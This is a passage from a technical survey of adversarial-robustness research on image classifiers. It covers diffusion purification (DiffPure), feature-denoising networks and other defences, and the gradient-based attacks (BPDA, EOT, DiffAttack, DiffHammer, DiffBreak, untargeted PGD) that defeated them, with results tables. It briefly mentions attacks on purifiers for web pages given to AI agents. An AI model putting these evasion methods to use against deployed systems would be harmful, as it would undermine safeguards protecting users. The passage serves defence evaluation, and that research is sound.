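Prakash and colleagues tested images that ResNet-50 classified correctly and took a majority vote over ten runs. Accuracy was 98.9% on clean images, 81.5% under the fast gradient sign method, 83.7% under an iterative version and 98.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Most of the benefit came from swapping pixels. Against the fast gradient sign method, swapping alone gave 79.7%, while wavelet denoising alone gave 40.6%. Swapping changed only about 0.1% of the pixels yet undid most of the attacks, so the adversarial examples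 must have been very fragile.

None of these attackers knew about the defence. Prakash and colleagues call them white-box in their introduction and black-box in a table caption. They made their transformation non-differentiable because they knew that attackers can differentiate through a transformation. They did not test PGD, arguing that it does not scale well to large images, or targeted attacks, because these are easier to resist.

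Athalye and Carlini used PGD on ImageNet, with BPDA for the pixel swaps, and reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255. Their targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time, where success meant that an image received the chosen label on nine out of ten draws. The swaps do little to hinder BPDA. Once the random choices are fixed, each swap copies a value, so treating the step as the identity is wrong for only about 100 pixels.

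### The dispute over oblivious attackers

Neither defence had been claimed to withstand an attacker who differentiates through it, so the re-tests matter only if such attackers matter. Athalye and Carlini wrote that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful". They explained that the oblivious attacker, a threat model Carlini had helped define, was meant to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Many earlier defences already passed that test. They expected any serious attacker to consider that a defence might be present, and even the usual black-box attacker, they noted, may know which defence is in use and lack only its parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

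Liao and colleagues thought that white-box attacks were less likely in practice than black-box attacks, and that resistance to black-box attacks was more desirable. The contest organisers accepted that denoising fails against an attacker who knows about it, but said that it can work in the black-box case, citing HGD's win. Uesato and colleagues reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%, but in the same paper they also credited it with real progress against black-box attackers.

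In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), including David Wagner, who defined the oblivious attacker with Carlini, develop this view further. They call the white-box attacker unrealistic because strong attacks take expertise and companies can keep their models' weights secret. Their attacker can use any public model for the same task, but cannot train a network or send many queries. They trained a classifier on adversarial images from a few public models and tested it against attacks from 24 public models and 11 algorithms. On ImageNet it kept 62% accuracy against the most damaging combination of model and algorithm, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on clean images was within two percentage points of an undefended model's.

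This is a stronger case than the one for HGD because it assumes that the attacker picks the best available attack, whereas HGD's contest score was an average. However, the attacker here lacks the classifier's weights, which HGD's oblivious attackers had. The result no longer applies if the weights leak or the attacker trains a model.

In some fields even PGD may be an unlikely threat. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients to evade detection. But if so, the main concern is simple attacks that need no gradients, which is an argument against adopting a defence like HGD.

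HGD's later record suggests that security against uninformed attackers is also short-lived. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), three of whom had worked on HGD, attacked four ordinary networks at 16/255 without using any defence. They smoothed the gradient with a blurring filter at every step, which approximates attacking many slightly shifted copies of the image at once. The table shows how often the resulting images fooled HGD.

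| Attack on the four ordinary networks | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 4.9% | 29.9% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 38.6% | 73.3% |
| Ten steps with random resizing and padding | 57.7% | 82.6% |

In the last row, the attack includes the contest's second-placed defence. The same smoothed attack fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, so an attacker did not need to know which of the eight was in place.

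Attackers still do much better when they know the defence, and they can guess it if it is a common transformation. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences on web-shop pages given to AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The informed attacker used BPDA for JPEG and averaged over only two draws of the noise per step.

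## Purifying images with diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to turn noise into pictures. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used one to clean images before classification, a defence they called DiffPure. Like HGD, DiffPure leaves the classifier unchanged, but its denoiser is trained without adversarial examples, and each run produces a slightly different image. In its first evaluation, DiffPure outperformed the best adversarially trained networks. Later researchers found faults in the gradients used in that evaluation and disagreed about how to count a successful attack on a randomised defence.

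### What a diffusion model learns

Training starts from a clean image x₀ and adds Gaussian noise in small steps. After t steps the noisy image is

xₜ = √α(t) · x₀ + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. A network ε_θ receives the noisy image and the time t, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best prediction of the clean image is an average of them, weighted by how likely each one is. Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves the noisy image towards the kind of image the network was trained on.

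To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeats a small denoising step:

xₜ₋₁ = [xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − α(t)) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)] / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

Here βₜ is the variance of the noise that training adds at step t. The last term adds a little fresh noise z of size σₜ.

### Drowning the perturbation in noise

DiffPure runs only the last part of this process. Time goes from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise), and the defender picks a time t\* near the start. Given a submitted image xₐ, the defender:

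1. adds noise up to time t\*, which gives √α(t\*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε;
2. runs the learned reverse process from t\* back to 0;
3. classifies the result.

Nie and colleagues used t\* = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget and 0.15 for ImageNet. Each denoising step covers 0.001 units of time, so purifying one image takes 100 or 150 runs of the denoiser.

With the usual noise schedule, α(0.1) is about 0.90, so on pixels scaled from −1 to 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 is 0.06 on that scale, about a fifth as large. At t\* = 0.3 the noise rises to 0.78 and the picture's contrast falls to 63% of the original, which destroys much of the fine detail. The noise has to be strong enough to remove the perturbation without making the denoiser produce a different picture.

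Comparing 0.06 with 0.32 overstates the defence's strength, because random noise mostly cancels across pixels. In a weighted sum of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size, the perturbation shifts the total about ten times as far as the noise typically does. Noise alone does not hide such a perturbation, so the defence also depends on how the denoiser responds to what is left.

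Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as noise increases, but this does not establish how close they are at t\* = 0.1. They also bounded the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. If δ is the perturbation, then with high probability

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(1/α(t\*) − 1) + C₂ · γ(t\*)

where γ(t\*) = −½ ln α(t\*), C₁ and C₂ are constants, and the denoiser's outputs are assumed to stay bounded. The last two terms grow with t\* and the first never shrinks. The bound is therefore smallest with no purification at all, and describes only the cost of adding noise.

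Purification adds random noise in the first step and again through z at every denoising step, so an attacker faces a different purified image each time. Making the reverse process deterministic cut the reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 39.86%.

### The original results

In the original evaluation, Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack on 512 images per dataset, averaging gradients over 20 draws. They ran both AutoAttack's standard mode and its mode for randomised defences, and reported the lower accuracy. The last column gives the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in their comparison.

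| Dataset and classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| ImageNet at 4/255, ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet at 4/255, WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet at 4/255, DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

DiffPure also defended against types of attack that adversarially trained networks had not seen in training. Under an attack that bends the image instead of changing pixel values directly, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

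A black-box attack lowered DiffPure's CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 85.42%, which Nie and colleagues took as evidence that the defence did not mask its gradients. This evidence is weak because DiffPure is randomised, and noise hinders black-box attacks too.

### Gradients through a hundred denoising steps

Ordinary backpropagation stores the denoiser's internal values at every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Earlier researchers often avoided this problem by using BPDA with the identity function, but DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the attack works against JPEG compression but not against diffusion purifiers. JPEG returns almost the same image, while a diffusion purifier makes structured changes even to clean images. Räber and colleagues used a trained U-net instead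 of the identity function, but its gradients were about as useful as random noise, even against a purifier with only nine steps.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. It starts from the purified image and solves a second equation backwards along the denoising path, recomputing the intermediate images. Memory use stays constant, but the gradient is accurate only if the solver's numerical errors are small. They checked this on a one-dimensional example with a known answer and no neural network, and found that smaller steps gave smaller errors.

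Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that adjoint gradients had weakened earlier attacks. Their attacker instead backpropagates through a surrogate that removes the same total noise as the full denoising process but in fewer, larger steps. The defender still runs the full process. The surrogate could use at most 20 denoising steps within 40 GB of memory. Their PGD attack ran for 200 iterations and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each. The table compares this attack with others on DiffPure, using WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

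| Attack at 8/255 | Gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Identity function | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Surrogate | 46.84% |

Changing only the source of the gradients lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by 27.5 points. AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with EOT, as it had been against the tuned version of BaRT. *ADBM* (2024) later ran PGD with exact gradients through all 100 steps, using many draws and iterations, and measured 45.83%, so the surrogate had evidently been a good approximation.

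Weak gradients had also hidden a harmful design choice in GDMP, another diffusion purifier from 2022. GDMP guides each denoising step towards the submitted image to preserve its content. Lee and Kim tested GDMP with guidance based on each of two similarity measures, and without guidance.

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
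| Squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The three versions look equally robust under BPDA. But a purifier that stays close to the submitted image also tends to keep the attacker's perturbation, and the last column shows how much this weakens the defence.

### DiffAttack: a loss at every step

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, blamed vanishing and exploding gradients, since a loss computed only at the classifier has to travel back through thousands of layers. They added a second loss inside the diffusion process. If xₜ is the noisy image on the way up to t\* and xₜ′ is the image at the same time on the way back down, the attacker also maximises

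𝔼ₜ[w(t) · d(xₜ, xₜ′)]

where d is a distance and w(t) a weight. This pushes the reconstruction away from the image it should recover and gives the attacker a signal at many points along the chain. They estimated the loss by purifying each image several times.

To save memory, Kang and colleagues used checkpointing, which meant storing only the images between steps and rerunning each step when they needed its gradient. This used less than a tenth of the memory of an earlier approach and gave exact gradients in principle. They reported that accuracy under their attack was more than 20 percentage points lower than under existing attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and more than 10 points lower on ImageNet at 4/255. Later comparisons suggest that the better gradients mattered more than the extra loss term.

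### DiffHammer: gradients that disagree

In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues argued that averaging gradients weakens an attack. If brightening a region fools half of the possible purifications and darkening it fools the other half, the average gradient is near zero. An EOT attack then makes no progress on either half, even though brightening the region would fool one of them.

DiffHammer looks for the largest group of purifications that a single perturbation can fool. At each step it:

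1. purifies the image ten times and computes the classifier's gradient at each result, without going back through the purifier;
2. estimates which purifications a shared perturbation could fool, and gives those more weight;
3. adds up the weighted gradients and sends the total back through one representative purification.

Backpropagating through one purification instead of ten saves about nine-tenths of the computing time.

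Wang and colleagues also objected to testing the final image only once. An attacker trying to log in to a system, for example, might need just one success and could submit the same image repeatedly. They therefore reported both the average accuracy over ten draws and the share of images labelled correctly on all ten. These are their results for DiffPure with the larger WideResNet-70-16 on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using ten draws per attack step:

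| Attack | Average over draws | Correct on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| DiffAttack | 57.60% | 33.79% |
| PGD | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The middle column is comparable with earlier results. Lee and Kim had measured 51.13% accuracy for the same classifier, and DiffHammer lowered that by about nine points. The last column measures something different, and more than 14 points of its loss occur without any attack.

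### DiffBreak: errors in the exact gradients

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in every earlier implementation of checkpointing that they examined. A widely used library rounded the time values, so the denoiser could run at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. For guided purifiers such as GDMP, attackers had also ignored the submitted image's influence on the guidance. Some had used different random noise in the two passes. Many had averaged over too few draws because their code processed them one at a time.

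With these faults fixed, Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack for 100 steps with ten draws per step on 256 CIFAR-10 images. The table uses WideResNet-70-16 and a budget of 8/255. (Their own table swaps the two DiffHammer figures in the first row.)

| Gradients and way of counting | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| DiffHammer team's PGD, any error in ten | 31.05% | 36.91% |
| Corrected gradients, any error in ten | 17.19% | 7.03% |
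| Corrected gradients, majority of ten wrong | 39.45% | 16.80% |

The second row overstates the attack's strength. Kassis and colleagues checked ten random purifications at every step, up to 1,000 per image, and stopped at the first error. A single misclassification therefore ended the attack, as it did with AutoAttack on BaRT.

Two of their other tests avoid this problem. In the first, they purified only the final image, 20 times, and counted any error as a success for the attacker. DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10 scored 30.86%, compared with 56.25% in the earlier work that introduced this test. In the second, they purified the final image once, and accuracy after just ten attack steps was 48.05%, which is between Lee and Kim's results for their two classifiers. Much of the apparent fall from about 50% to 17% therefore comes from the stricter count.

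Kassis and colleagues proposed taking a majority vote when using a diffusion purifier, so that one unlucky draw no longer decides the label. Even with the vote, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was far below its original 70%. On ImageNet at 4/255, with 16 draws per step and a vote over eight, it was 29.69% with WideResNet-50-2 and 32.81% with DeiT-S.

Kassis and colleagues also disputed Wang and colleagues' account of conflicting gradients. Under the majority vote, DiffHammer with corrected gradients beat ordinary AutoAttack on DiffPure by only three images out of 256, and did 8.6 points worse on GDMP. On the any-error count, however, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues attributed that gap to chance, but it amounts to 18 images, so the disagreement isn't fully settled.

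Kassis and colleagues argued that exact gradients let an attacker steer the denoiser, itself a neural network, towards an output that the classifier gets wrong. HGD had failed for the same basic reason. They were replying to supporters of diffusion purification, who had reasoned that the denoiser always returns the image to the range of natural pictures, where the classifier works well.

Their strongest attack drops the usual limit on how much each pixel may change. It gives each pixel its own small smoothing filter and learns the filters' weights, which produces broad, smooth changes that random noise does not easily wash out. It keeps the changes hard to see by limiting a perceptual distance, which is based on how differently a network responds to the original and altered images. With 128 draws per step and a majority vote over 128 purifications, DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10.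 On ImageNet, with smaller samples, it kept 0%. These figures can't be compared with results at 8/255, because individual pixels may change by more than that.

### Evaluations in 2026

Newer purifiers create new ways for an attack to get the gradient wrong. Some clean an image by running an optimisation loop that follows the gradient of a diffusion model. *TARO* (2026) points out that an attacker who backpropagates through such a loop needs second derivatives, because the loop itself contains first derivatives. If the software treats the inner gradient as a constant, the attack runs normally but omits part of the true gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers exact gradients for diffusion purifiers and for older ones based on energy models, another kind of generative model.

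Exact gradients do not guarantee a strong attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* differentiated through every denoising step of two purifiers for web-shop pages. Running the attack longer, for up to 180 steps, lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points and the other's by 2.5. In a test on only ten pages, the perturbation budget was raised to 128/255, where almost every attack should succeed, yet the purifiers still scored 30% and 35%. This suggests that the accuracy measured at smaller budgets is too high.

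### Better purifiers and adversarial training

Lee and Kim also designed a stronger purifier. It noises and denoises the image eight times, adding less noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. They compared it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using WideResNet-28-10, and on ImageNet at 4/255, using ResNet-50. They attacked the purifiers using PGD with 20 draws per step.

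| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% | 63.86% | 39.11% |
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.60% | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% | 70.74% | 42.15% |

On CIFAR-10, the new purifier scores seven points higher than adversarial training under AutoAttack but ten points lower under PGD. PGD is the stronger attack here, so adversarial training is the better defence. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports the same reversal, although it proposes its own purifier. That purifier guides the denoising with a signal meant to resist attack, and the paper reports a gain of 17.22 points on ImageNet under PGD with EOT.

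Purification looks better on ImageNet in Lee and Kim's table, but their ImageNet attack ran for only 20 steps. DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 later scored 29.69%, almost ten points below the 39.25% that Nie and colleagues measured for adversarial training on the same architecture, using AutoAttack at the same budget.

Other defenders responded by using adversarial examples to train the denoiser. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concluded that ordinary diffusion purifiers evade attacks through randomness and do little to remove perturbations. Its method reshapes adversarial perturbations to look more like Gaussian noise, then adds them to the diffusion model's training images. This loses one advantage of the original idea, which was that the denoiser needed no knowledge of the attack.

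Placing a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped. One classifier scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 noising steps and 52.97% with 200. Wang and colleagues saw a similar fall, from 60.0% to 51.75%, averaged over draws. The classifier had learned to handle small worst-case changes, and the purifier probably adds larger changes of a different kind. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey does better under AutoAttack than DiffPure did even before the re-tests.

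### The cost of purifying and of checking

An adversarially trained network classifies an image in one pass, but DiffPure first runs a large denoiser 100 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that this rules out real-time use. Lee and Kim's purifier does ten runs of 470 denoising steps each, or 4,700 denoiser passes for one small image. A majority vote over 128 DiffPure runs takes 12,800 passes.

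Attacking the defence multiplies these numbers again. PGD with 200 steps, 20 draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw requires 400,000 forward passes per image, plus the backward passes. A surrogate with five denoising steps reduces the forward passes to 20,000. Räber and colleagues needed two days on two A100 graphics processors for one successful attack on a diffusion purifier. Kassis and colleagues made their evaluation up to 41 times faster by processing draws in parallel and stopping early.

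Because this takes so much computation, most of the CIFAR-10 results above come from only 256 or 512 images, which gives a standard error of two to three points near 50% accuracy. The gap between DiffPure's original 70.64% and the later figures of about 46% is far larger than this error, but many claimed differences between rival attacks and newer purifiers are not.

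## Denoising features inside the network

HGD and DiffPure clean an image before the classifier receives it. In 2018 Cihang Xie and colleagues instead placed denoisers between the classifier's layers and trained the whole network adversarially. The network kept 42.6% accuracy on ImageNet under a 2,000-step white-box attack, and a larger version won the 2018 defence contest. But most of that robustness came from adversarial training, and the denoisers' contribution almost disappeared when other researchers used untargeted attacks.

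### Noise in the feature maps

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, or channels, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Xie and colleagues compared feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 for clean images and for versions attacked with a perturbation budget of 16/255. One attacked picture of a digital clock looked almost unchanged, but the network labelled it "space heater". A feature map that was active mainly at the informative parts of the clean picture was also active across irrelevant regions of the attacked one.

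The perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel but not the change to the features. Liao and colleagues had already measured how the error grows from layer to layer. Xie and colleagues relied on visual comparisons because they found feature noise hard to compare across networks. Adding a denoiser and retraining changes the scale of all the features, so noise levels before and after are not comparable. The evidence for their method is therefore its accuracy under attack.

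### The denoising block

Each denoising block filters the features, passes the result through a 1×1 convolution and adds it to the original features:

output = x + W · D(x)

D is the filter, and W is the 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. Filtering removes useful detail along with noise, so the block keeps the original x through a skip connection, and training determines how much of the filtered version to add. Xie and colleagues put one block at the end of each of the four main stages of a ResNet-152.

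They tried four filters. The mean and median filters replace each value with the average or the middle value of a 3×3 window. A bilateral filter takes a weighted average over the window and gives more weight to positions with similar features. Non-local means does the same over the entire feature map:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the list of channel values at position i, f sets the weight of position j, and C is a normalising factor. In the version that worked best, called Gaussian, C is the sum of the weights and

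f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ)ᵀφ(xⱼ) / √d)

where θ and φ are learned 1×1 convolutions and d is the number of channels.

Suppose a feature map has one channel and three positions, and θ and φ leave the values unchanged, so f is exp(xᵢxⱼ). The first two positions lie on the same object. Both had the value 2 until an attacker lowered the second to 1. The third position is background and has the value −1.

| Value | Weight on 2 | Weight on 1 | Weight on −1 | Filtered value |
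|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 1.87 |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 1.64 |
| −1 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% | −0.65 |

The filter moves the damaged value from 1 to 1.64, most of the way back to 2, and keeps the background separate. A plain average would replace all three values with 0.67. If W multiplies the filtered values by 0.5, the block's outputs are 2.94, 1.82 and −1.32, so the damaged value rises from 50% to 62% of its neighbour's.

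This is almost the same as the self-attention used in transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Self-attention computes the weights in the same way, with θ(xᵢ) as the "query" and φ(xⱼ) as the "key", but then averages a third learned version of each xⱼ, called the "value". The denoising block averages xⱼ itself, so each of its output channels still corresponds to the same input channel.

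A simpler version uses the dot product xᵢᵀxⱼ as the weight and divides by the number of positions N, which needs no learned parameters. Rearranging its formula shows what it does:

yᵢ = [(1/N) · Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ] · xᵢ

The matrix in brackets is the same at every position. It strengthens combinations of channels that are common across the image relative to rare ones. With a single channel, it can only multiply every value by the same number, so 2, 1 and −1 become 4, 2 and −2. On ImageNet, this version did almost as well as the Gaussian one.

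### Training with the denoisers in place

The denoising blocks use no randomness and are differentiable, so an attacker can use PGD without EOT or BPDA. HGD also had usable gradients, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The two defences differ mainly in how they were trained. Liao and colleagues trained HGD on adversarial images made by attacking a network without the denoiser, while Xie and colleagues attacked the current network, including its denoising blocks, throughout training.

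For each batch, they ran 30 steps of PGD towards a randomly chosen wrong class, with a maximum perturbation of 16/255, then updated the weights once using only the attacked images. Training a ResNet-152 this way took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, even without the denoising blocks.

Gradient attacks can miss adversarial examples even in a deterministic, differentiable network if its loss surface is uneven. This happened with *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which held the previous best result on ImageNet. It added a term to adversarial training that encourages a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its attacked version, and reported 27.9% accuracy at 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released models and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy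 considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of images received the attacker's chosen label. The method's designers accepted this result but said that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models.

Partly for this reason, Xie and colleagues ran much longer attacks than usual. The table gives accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 16/255, with a random target class for each image.

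| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, logit pairing | 27.9% | – | – |
| ResNet-101, adversarial training | 49.7% | – | – |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 52.5% | – | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training and denoising | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

Accuracy changed little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps of PGD, so the attack had nearly converged. The denoising network was 3.2 points more accurate than the plain ResNet-152 after 10 steps and 3.4 points more accurate after 2,000. If the denoising blocks had only slowed the attack, this gap should have shrunk as the attack ran longer.

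### How much the denoisers contributed

The abstract compares 55.7% for the network with denoising blocks with 27.9% for logit pairing, a gain of almost 28 points. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 without the blocks already scores about 25 points higher than logit pairing, and the blocks add the remaining 3.2. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that this ResNet-152 and the logit pairing model differ in architecture and implementation as well as in method.

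Even this smaller gain comes partly from higher accuracy on clean images, where the adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 62.32% without the blocks and 65.30% with them. Accuracy under the 10-step attack was 84% of clean accuracy without the blocks and 85% with them. If that ratio had stayed at 84%, the higher clean accuracy alone would have raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points. By the same calculation, higher clean accuracy accounts for 1.9 of the 3.4 points gained under the 2,000-step attack.

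The denoising blocks barely changed clean accuracy after ordinary training. A ResNet-152 trained on clean images scored 78.91% without them and 79.08% with them, and the other filters also stayed within about 0.2 points of the baseline. The blocks therefore noticeably improve clean accuracy only when combined with adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy by more than 13 points with or without them.

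To test whether the filters helped or only the extra layers did, Xie and colleagues trained a "null" version of the block that keeps the 1×1 convolution and skip connection but has no filter. It has exactly as many parameters as the blocks with mean, median or dot-product filters. Under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, every filter did better than both the null block and four ordinary residual blocks. The null block's weaker result is the best evidence that filtering itself helped against this attack.

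Filtering alone was harmful, though. Removing the 1×1 convolution lowered the network's accuracy from 55.7% to 52.1% against a 10-step attack, and from 45.5% to 36.8% against a 100-step attack. The plain ResNet-152, which has no denoising blocks, did better, keeping 39.2% accuracy even after 2,000 steps. Without the skip connection, training failed. The network evidently needs both filtered and unfiltered features, and a learned way of combining them.

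The choice of filter mattered more against black-box attacks. Xie and colleagues used the five attacks from the 2017 contest and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. HGD's accuracy under this rule had been almost zero.

| Blocks added to the adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Four null blocks | 44.1% |
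| Four blocks with a mean, median or bilateral filter | 43.6–44.4% |
| Four blocks with non-local means, dot product | 46.2% |
| Four blocks with non-local means, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| A Gaussian block after every residual block | 49.5% |

The 3×3 filters did no better than the null block here, so only averaging over the whole map had a clear benefit.

### The 2018 competition

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defences applied this all-or-nothing rule to 48 attacks that the defenders had not seen. The test images were secret and resembled ImageNet, and the budget was 32/255, twice what Xie and colleagues had trained on. Their entry used a larger network, a ResNeXt-101, with a denoising block after every residual block. Its accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up. The rest of the more than 20 entries scored below 10%, many of them below 1%.

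The rule is much stricter than the 2017 contest's use of average accuracy. If each of 48 attacks fooled a defence on a different random 2% of images, its average accuracy would be 98%, but it would classify only about 38% of images correctly under every attack (0.98⁴⁸). Real attacks succeed on overlapping sets of images, so the loss is usually smaller.

The contest was a black-box test, and nobody entered the same network without its denoising blocks. The closest comparison with and without them is in the table above, where blocks throughout the network added 6.4 points. Under white-box PGD at 16/255, the winning entry scored 56.0% after 10 steps and 40.4% after 100. The smaller ResNet-152 with four blocks scored 45.5% after 100 steps, although its training settings also differed slightly.

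### Random targets and untargeted attacks

All the white-box results above come from attacks towards a random wrong class. With logits f, true class y and random target r, such an attack maximises

f_r(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

An untargeted attack replaces f_r with the highest logit of any wrong class, and that class may change as the attack runs.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a beagle a logit of 10 for "beagle", 8 for "basset hound" and 0 for "teapot", and the attacker's budget is enough to narrow the gap between any two logits by up to 5. An untargeted attack can make the network classify the photograph as a basset hound. An attack aimed at "teapot" only narrows that gap from 10 to 5, so it fails and the image counts as correctly classified. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, and a randomly chosen one rarely has a logit close to that of the correct class.

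Athalye and colleagues recommended targeted attacks on ImageNet, but Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that this advice does not apply to showing that a defence is secure.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran both kinds of attack on adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks with and without denoising blocks. At 16/255 they used Xie and colleagues' published networks, and at 4/255 they trained their own. The last column gives the share of images the network assigned to the random target class.

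| Budget and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted | Random target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255, with denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 4/255, adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255, with denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

Under an untargeted attack at 16/255, the denoising network kept 7.5% accuracy, compared with 42.6% under an attack with random targets. The difference is even clearer at 4/255, where the untargeted attack lowered accuracy by about 31 points, while the targeted attack made the network predict the random target for only 0.4% of images. That success rate alone would make the network look almost invulnerable.

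The advantage of the denoising blocks also nearly vanished. They were 1.2 percentage points ahead at the larger budget and 0.8 points behind at the smaller one. These differences amount to 12 and 8 of the 1,000 images Qin and colleagues tested and could easily be due to chance, so a small benefit is possible but not established.

Training on targeted examples may have contributed to the low accuracy at 16/255. Xie and colleagues trained this way, which Engstrom and colleagues had criticised in logit pairing because the attacker in adversarial training is supposed to maximise the loss for the true class. But the budget itself is probably the larger problem. Qin and colleagues trained without random targets, penalising the network when its loss departed from a linear approximation near each image. Their method reached 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack at 4/255 but only 6.1% at 16/255.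 In images attacked at the larger budget, they saw what looked like parts of other objects superimposed on the picture. They suspected that 16/255 was too large for a fair test on ImageNet, since a perturbation is supposed to be imperceptible.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) also used untargeted white-box attacks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. The denoising network did best of the eight ImageNet models, which they attributed to its adversarial training. The other seven included models that used JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, or logit pairing, but no adversarially trained ResNet-152 without the denoising blocks. The ranking therefore shows that the complete network was strong for its time, but not whether the denoising blocks contributed to this.

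### Later feature-level modules

Like this one, most later feature-level defences have been additions to adversarial training. One example is the feature sparsification in Bunzel's top CIFAR-10 network. The k-winners-take-all defence, which used a different kind of sparsity, failed in 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues found that it relied on obfuscated gradients. It kept only the k largest activations in a layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could abruptly change which ones were kept.

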